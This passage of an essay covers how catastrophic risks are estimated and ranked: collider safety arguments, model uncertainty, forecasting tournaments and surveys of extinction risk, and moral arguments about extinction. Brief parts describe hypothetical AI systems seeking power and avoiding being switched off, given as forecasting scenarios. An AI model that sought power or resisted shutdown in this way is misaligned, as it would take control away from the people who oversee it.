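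Kent's figure of 120 deaths shows that the upper limit was not enough reassurance by itself, but it does not show that RHIC was dangerous. The true risk could be far lower than the limit, and Kent writes that it is exactly zero if current theory is right. The multiplication is an ordinary way to compare a small chance of a huge disaster with the certainty of a smaller one, although the leader of the CERN group that examined the risk called it "absurd". Kent did not examine whether the theoretical arguments were strong enough on their own.

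### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, reaches higher energies than RHIC. A panel found no danger in 2003, and CERN asked five physicists, four of whom worked there, to update the panel's work before the machine started. In their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had hit the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. That is equivalent to running the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times, and cosmic rays hitting the Sun have done the equivalent of about a billion runs.

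Most of the public concern was about black holes, and the difference between fast and slow products mattered here too. Ellis and colleagues answered it with several arguments, each of which still applies if the ones before it fail:

1. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes at all. They are possible only in some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space.
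2. A microscopic black hole should decay almost instantly. Nobody has directly observed black holes evaporating, but anything that forms from ordinary particles should also be able to decay into them.
3. A black hole that did not decay would probably have an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of charged black holes from cosmic rays, and both still exist.
4. If black holes were somehow both stable and uncharged, very dense stars would have captured the ones that cosmic rays made there. Dangerous black holes would then have destroyed those stars.

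*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) works out the last argument in detail. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars known to have lasted a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. Giddings and Mangano made pessimistic assumptions throughout, using the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star.

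Physicists have to repeat such safety analyses for more powerful machines. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) examined a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's collision energy and ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small leaves out model uncertainty, the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposed a way to include it.

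Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, A that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A that it has a serious flaw. The argument must be either sound or flawed, so the total probability of catastrophe is

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A).

The probability of two things both being true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule to both terms gives

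P(X) = P(A)P(X|A) + P(¬A)P(X|¬A).

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report provides only this number, but a decision should depend on P(X).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹. Readers think there is a 10⁻³ chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a 10⁻⁴ chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷.

The risk is about a hundred times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the risk would still be about 10⁻⁷.

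A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Dar and colleagues' calculation for RHIC takes about 30 steps. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, far larger than the risk they calculated.

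Mistakes can enter through the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. The Castle Bravo surprise came from an incomplete model. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physical theory of his time did not include radioactivity, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

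Using several independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The successive arguments about black holes at the LHC reduce the risk of error in this way, but they share some physics, so a single mistake could affect several. Ord and colleagues praised the use of several arguments but did not think the LHC's safety report should be the final word.

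### The limits of the correction

Nobody knows how to estimate P(X|¬A). In the example above, changing only that number gives very different answers:

| Risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | About 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 10⁻⁹ |

Ord and colleagues used 10⁻³ in their own example, but a flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues made a similar point about RHIC, that the assumptions that undermine the cosmic-ray limits do not make the collider any more likely to produce strangelets.

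RHIC had been running for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument, which is that only survivors can make it. They corrected for this and concluded that the yearly risk from colliders was below 10⁻¹², a stricter limit than the one Dar and colleagues had calculated. The original reasoning was incomplete, but its conclusion that the risk was low still held.

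One could also use the formula to raise doubts about almost anything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can suggest how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Colliders differ because physicists have described possible mechanisms for disaster, even if they are very unlikely. Bostrom's main worry about physics experiments was mechanisms that nobody had thought of. The formula allows for this possibility but cannot show how likely it is.

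The correction matters most for extremely small risks. If the estimated risk were 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument would change the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The correction can also lower an estimate, as it should when there are doubts about an argument that a catastrophe is almost certain.

Even after the correction, physics experiments remain low on the list. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 over a century, is more than 300,000 times the illustrative 10⁻⁷. Physicists can also cite billions of years of natural collisions, but engineered viruses and advanced AI have no comparable record.

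## How likely is each catastrophe, and how good are the estimates?

Without such a record, researchers have mostly had to ask people what they think. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median guesses of people at a conference in Oxford. Ord gave his own estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent four months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Rose Hadshar summarized the results with the institute. In 2023 another team surveyed AI researchers about AI alone, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the main result.

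The figures for groups are medians, so half the group gave a higher number and half a lower one. Dashes mark missing figures.

| | Oxford conference, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Tournament experts, 2022 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome counted | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
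| Horizon | 2100 | About 2120 | 2100 | 2100 | None stated |
| All causes | 19% | 17% (1 in 6) | 6% | 1% | – |
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | – | 0.01% | – |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | – |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | – | 0.0018% | – |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | – | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.0043% | – |

The estimates in these columns are for different outcomes. Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, so Ord could agree with the superforecasters about extinction and still give a higher number. The AI researchers were also judging an outcome broader than extinction. The difference between the 2100 and 2120 horizons probably matters much less.

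### The Oxford survey

Participants at the 2008 conference estimated a 5% chance of extinction from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, the same as from AI. They put a nanotechnology accident at 0.5%, all wars together at 4% and nuclear terrorism at 0.03%. Few researchers today would consider nanotechnology as likely as AI to cause extinction, so the survey partly reflects what that audience was discussing.

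Sandberg and Bostrom also asked about smaller disasters. For natural pandemics, the median estimate was a 60% chance of at least a million deaths, 5% of at least a billion and 0.05% of extinction. For AI, it was 10% for at least a million deaths and 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction. The respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

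Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the risk was zero. They also warned of unpacking bias, in which people give a danger a higher probability when it is divided into vivid parts. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to be more worried than most.

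### Ord's estimates and his 2024 update

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total of 1 in 6. He put engineered pandemics and "unforeseen" human-made risks at 1 in 30 each, and a group of "other" risks that includes nanotechnology and dystopias at 1 in 50. Nearly a third of the total therefore comes from dangers he had not identified or had grouped as miscellaneous. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each.

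Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether anybody can be that precise about these risks. A reader replied that the factor follows from Ord's rounding. If he rounds to the nearest power of ten, a number can be wrong by up to √10, or about 3.2, before it should round to a different power. So the caveat means only that Ord believes he has the right power of ten, and his critics doubt that he does.

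In February 2024 Ord reviewed four of the risks. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the highest of the standard emissions scenarios. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of New START, and a collapse in funding for arms control work after a foundation that had provided about 45% of it withdrew.

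Ord found it unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had risen or fallen. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, but scientists had produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. AI companies were racing each other, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Ord gave no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that none of these developments was large enough to change them.

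He was reassured about AI partly because language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in 2020, were not inherently agents. Companies have since turned them into agents, as he expected they could, which weakens that reason.

Some critics think Ord's largest estimates are far too high. One of them, Fodor, puts the risk from AI by 2120 at 0.0005% in an estimate listed by Hadshar, 20,000 times lower than Ord's. Fodor argues that Ord neglects how many things must go wrong. For an engineered pandemic to end humanity, a sufficiently deadly pathogen must be possible, scientists must become able to make it, and somebody must make and release it. Public health measures and medicine must then both fail.

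Listing the steps is useful, but it doesn't settle the number. If each of the five has a 1 in 10 chance of happening given the ones before it, the risk is 1 in 100,000. If each has a 1 in 2 chance, the risk is 1 in 32, almost exactly Ord's figure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same method for AI and got a much higher result than Fodor. He gave these probabilities for the period to 2070, each assuming the ones before:

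- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act at an advanced level: 65%.
- People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of them do seek power, with very large effects, such as over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

Multiplying these gives about 14%. Carlsmith's final estimate, after considering whether people would lose control permanently, was 5%.

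### How the tournament worked

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar's summary lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its tables include answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

About 500 people applied to take part as experts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes how the experts were selected. The organisers advertised through universities, companies, think tanks and their own contacts, then checked applicants' publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. It included only about ten experts on nuclear weapons, and the 3% figure for AI extinction is the median of 29 people's estimates.

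According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement treat existential risk as a priority, so some of the difference between the groups' estimates may come from who signed up rather than from expertise.

The tournament had four stages:

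1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made final changes.

People had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each person also got a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as AI test scores.

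### Paying people to predict the end of the world

For the nearer questions, the organisers set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected result if they report what they really believe. The best-known rule of this kind, the Brier score, charges a forecaster (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the probability they gave. Somebody who truly believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

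q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

They can't change the first term. The second is zero only if p = q, so they do best by being honest.

For rare events, however, the rule barely penalizes a wrong answer. An expert who believed the risk was 3% but reported 0.38% would expect to lose only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, on a scale where the largest penalty is 1. Experts would also have to wait until 2100 for the bonus, and could not collect it if humanity had gone extinct.

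*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. For questions about the distant future, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, without payment for accuracy, and could earn money by predicting what the experts and superforecasters would say. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

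Karger and his colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using short-term questions. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people who received no such incentive. But the method works only if the group whose answers people are predicting is accurate. If superforecasters make the same mistake about AI, reciprocal scoring will reward others for predicting that mistake.

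In the tournament, people who scored well on this measure thought extinction less likely. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, just five people, put it at 0.24%. Hadshar points out a weakness in this evidence. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts together.

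### What the participants predicted

The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9%. The two groups differed by a larger ratio on extinction, with medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

The superforecasters' figures show how much the ranking of risks can depend on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe to give a rough chance that a catastrophe of each kind would lead to extinction.

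| Cause | Kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Leaves fewer than 5,000 by 2100 | Implied chance of extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1 in 12 |

In the tournament's forecasts, nuclear war was the most likely catastrophe, but AI was the most likely cause of extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, suggests AI may have ranked higher for extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

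Superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord thought engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His broader definition could explain only part of this reversal. The tournament's estimates for pathogens are also less reliable than its others, because participants answered those questions in a single survey afterwards, without debating them. The organisers' funders worried that a debate might spread dangerous ideas.

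Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability for natural causes, about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts were not just pessimistic about everything or bad with small numbers. The two groups disagreed about risks for which they had no past frequencies to work from.

### Why nobody changed their mind

AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the debate, and superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points shrank by more than half, but the experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubts that the change means much. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so it is hard to measure how much the debate persuaded anyone.

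Karger thought some of the debates were excellent, but others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. In one debate, an expert cited Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, wrote that he had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that the organisers had spread people's attention over too many questions. Several of his opponents thought recent progress in AI was hype.

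Another explanation, from Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, is that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. People who weighed evidence carefully should have moved closer to agreement after four months. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

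The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its next project was smaller and more intensive, bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed.

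They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the dispute. They expected even the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One question was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics thought this had a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but said that if it did, they would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold, to 1%.

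Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. When Karger's team asked about the next 1,000 years and widened the set of disasters to include the death of half the population, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when AI will become dangerous. The sceptics did not think people would keep it safe indefinitely.

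### The 38 questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
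| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

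The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

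The experts were less wrong about AI progress, which is some reason to trust their higher estimates of AI risk, but it seems to justify only part of the gap between their estimates and the superforecasters'. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human workers cheaply would arrive by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who had been too slow to expect powerful AI might therefore reasonably multiply the risk by four or five, but would still be well below the experts. The rest of the gap concerns what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, which no mathematics test can measure.

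The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy gives no good reason to favor either the worried or the unworried participants.

Longer waits will help only a little. Suppose someone in 2022 found the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally believable, and AI has not destroyed humanity by 2100. The probability that the lower figure was the better one would then be

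0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%.

Even waiting until the end of the century would reveal little about whether superforecasters or experts were more accurate. Earlier events are more informative, and the next set of questions about them will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

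### AI researchers and public statements

The 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the question in the first table. Their median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The share varied with the wording of the question. Many of these researchers build AI systems and understand them well, but they are not necessarily experts on war, government or how societies recover. Their answers also predate the AI agents of 2026.

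No newer survey of similar size covers the same ground. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of people attending an event at Harvard University, and their mean answer before it began was 50.5%. The result is weak evidence of how AI researchers' views have changed since 2023, because the respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and the organisers had changed the question. They added a condition that AI development was "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space.

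In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported that 241 language models from 33 developers gave an average answer of about 10% to the 2023 question. The models learned from many of the same texts, including people's arguments about this question, so their answers don't amount to 241 new opinions.

Some current and former employees of AI companies have given much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from this year. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

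These statements show serious concern among people who know the technology, but it makes no sense to average them. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance that one of these would happen, his figure would imply an overall risk of at least 35%, and quoting 70% as his overall estimate would misreport him. Earlier estimates range even more widely. Grey and Segerie list figures from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). They warn that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others a permanent loss of power. Journalists also have more reason to report alarming estimates than dull ones.

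### The effect of the question

The institute asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. The institute then showed them the known odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell by a factor of about 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

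Psychologists call this influence anchoring. People who are unsure of a number stay close to one they have just seen. When the researchers removed the lowest of the example odds, several people chose the new lowest. They may have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and had no particular number in mind.

The examples could also have corrected an earlier error. Many people rarely think about probabilities below 1%, so "2%" may be their way of saying "probably not". Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and extinction but suggested a risk of about 15%. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After learning that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of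 around 1 in 50,000.

When Karger gave the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on them, since superforecasters use probabilities constantly and most experts already had a view. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change their answers by a factor of 600. Until somebody runs the test, the way the organisers asked the question may matter more than the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

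### Are the numbers worth using?

Engineers have better methods for systems they understand. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how American regulators estimated the danger from nuclear reactors in 1975. The regulators divided a possible accident into the failures of pumps, valves and operators, gave each failure a probability, and combined the probabilities. This works if engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Nobody can yet do that for an AI system that people use for almost anything. Researchers can still model the steps leading to an accident, but they must ask experts for many of the probabilities, and the experts may be badly calibrated.

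Past harm is also a poor guide to future risk. titotal notes that extrapolating from past deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would reflect today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

Ranking the risks can add a further error, called the optimizer's curse. Suppose there are ten dangers, each with a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. There is then a 98% chance, or 1 − (2/3)^10, that the danger at the top of the list will look like a 1 in 100 risk, even though it is no worse than the others. The effect is strongest for speculative dangers, because their estimates have the largest errors. This is a reason to suspect that Ord's figure for AI is too high. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI belongs near the top, since several groups separately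 put it there, although they may share mistakes.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. That is right for any policy that would be sensible if the risk were 3% but foolish if it were 0.38%, because nobody has shown that people can tell a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk.

But a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much to spend on each danger, and its decision will imply some view of the risks. Karger argues that it is better to state that view openly so that others can say where they disagree. He compares this to surveys of economists' inflation forecasts, which have run since the 1960s and are useful partly because they show how opinion changes. Forecasts have also helped to locate disagreements. The project with 22 people showed that sceptics and worriers were closer in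 their views of the next 1,000 years than most people would have guessed.

A group's comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than its absolute numbers. Someone who thinks the world is fragile tends to give high figures for AI, pathogens and nuclear war alike, and this tendency partly cancels out when one compares the risks. Even these comparisons are not enough to decide how to divide money among the risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, they gave the largest share to AI.

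## Which risk should come first once the probabilities are given?

The superforecasters' choice may have been consistent with their forecasts. It can make sense to spend more on the less likely disaster if it would do more lasting damage, or if money would do more to prevent it. So people who agree on every probability can still rank the same risks differently.

Suppose that risk A has a 10% chance of killing 100 million people and risk B has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths:

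A: 0.10 × 100 million = 10 million

B: 0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

A comes first, but only just. Anyone who put B at 0.13% instead of 0.1% would reverse the order.

Counting future people as well makes B much worse. About 130 million babies are born each year, so extinction would prevent roughly 13 billion births over the next century. B's death toll and lost births would then total about 21 billion, or 21 million when multiplied by its probability. A stays at 10 million if the survivors soon make up for the lost births. That seems a fair assumption for a disaster that kills one person in 82, since Bostrom points out that the world wars and the Spanish flu hardly show on a graph of world population. B overtakes A once we count about 14 years of lost births.

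The cost of reducing each risk can reverse the order again. Suppose $1 billion would cut the chance of A by a fifth, from 10% to 8%, but the chance of B by only a twentieth, from 0.1% to 0.095%. The money would save 2 million expected lives if spent on A and about 1.1 million if spent on B.

| What one counts | Risk A | Risk B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 10% | 0.1% | A |
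| Expected deaths | 10 million | 8.2 million | A |
| Expected deaths and lost births over a century | 10 million | 21 million | B |
| The same, saved by spending $1 billion | 2 million | 1.1 million | A |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years, saved by spending $1 billion | 2 million | 500 billion | B |

### Why extinction might deserve extra weight

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known case for the last row in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 82 million deaths.

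Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war. A war that killed everyone would end the history of civilisation rather than interrupt it. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted one day, 10,000 years of civilisation would take up less than a second.

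This assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would eventually rebuild. If they never could, most of the loss would have happened before the last person died. Parfit's argument therefore gives extra weight to anything that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, including a collapse without extinction.

Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States for a 2019 study. Most wanted to prevent extinction but did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster humanity could recover from. More people saw it as uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. Many people may therefore disagree with Parfit because they are thinking about the deaths and not what comes afterwards, although some would presumably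 still disagree after thinking about both.

Bostrom turned the argument into a calculation. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶.

Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives, which is 100 million. This is his cautious estimate. He thinks there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if people settled other planets and future minds ran on computers. Giving that figure only a 1% chance of being correct, he values a risk reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

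The calculation relies on several moral assumptions, which Bostrom states. A life usually has positive value, and two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. A life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives, or on whether they already exist or will exist only because of what we do now. Someone who rejects the last assumption may think extinction is terrible for the people it kills but deny that it wrongs people who never exist. That person would still put A before B, because A's expected death toll is higher.

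Bostrom concludes from the calculation that, as a rule of thumb, we should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok". Under it, A matters only if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, for example by starting a war.

Maxipok differs from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never reduce existential risk to zero, so the worst case of any action is that humanity is about to end. Under maximin, we should therefore do whatever is best if the end is near. Bostrom notes that this would mean everyone should start partying, which he finds implausible.

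Maxipok also has the obvious weakness that it treats all OK outcomes alike, so it gives no reason to prefer a future without malaria to one with it, unless malaria affects existential risk. Bostrom says that the rule has no "absolute validity" and that other moral aims exist. He offers it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and argues that such concern is too scarce to use on projects that achieve far less.

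### Tiny probabilities and enormous numbers

Other people can exploit someone who always multiplies probability by value. In a dialogue Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward obtained by magic. Pascal thinks this almost impossible. But if he gives it one chance in a quadrillion, the mugger can promise more than a quadrillion times the value of the wallet, and the deal looks good.

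Critics worry that the argument about extinction works the same way. With 10⁵² lives at stake, almost any story about how a project might prevent extinction, however unlikely, would justify funding the project.

One reply is that the main risks are not this small. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI implies 31 million expected deaths among people alive today, three times as many as risk A. Reducing that risk slightly is ordinary safety work, much as a seat belt only slightly reduces the chance of dying on one journey. This reply justifies working on large risks, but not the calculations that count 10⁵² lives, which would favour an extremely speculative project over a reliable one.

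Ignoring all tiny probabilities isn't a satisfactory solution either. Suppose people ignore every risk below one in a million, and there are a million independent risks just under that limit. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 63%.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to find a rule that avoids these problems. Suppose a person is certain to receive a benefit and can exchange it for one that is ten times as large but 1% less likely. The trade looks sensible, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After about 1,375 trades, however, the person has a one-in-a-million chance of an unimaginably large benefit and will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, the person must at some point refuse a vastly larger benefit because it is slightly less likely, or accept that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being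 better than C. Each option has defenders, but all are hard to accept.

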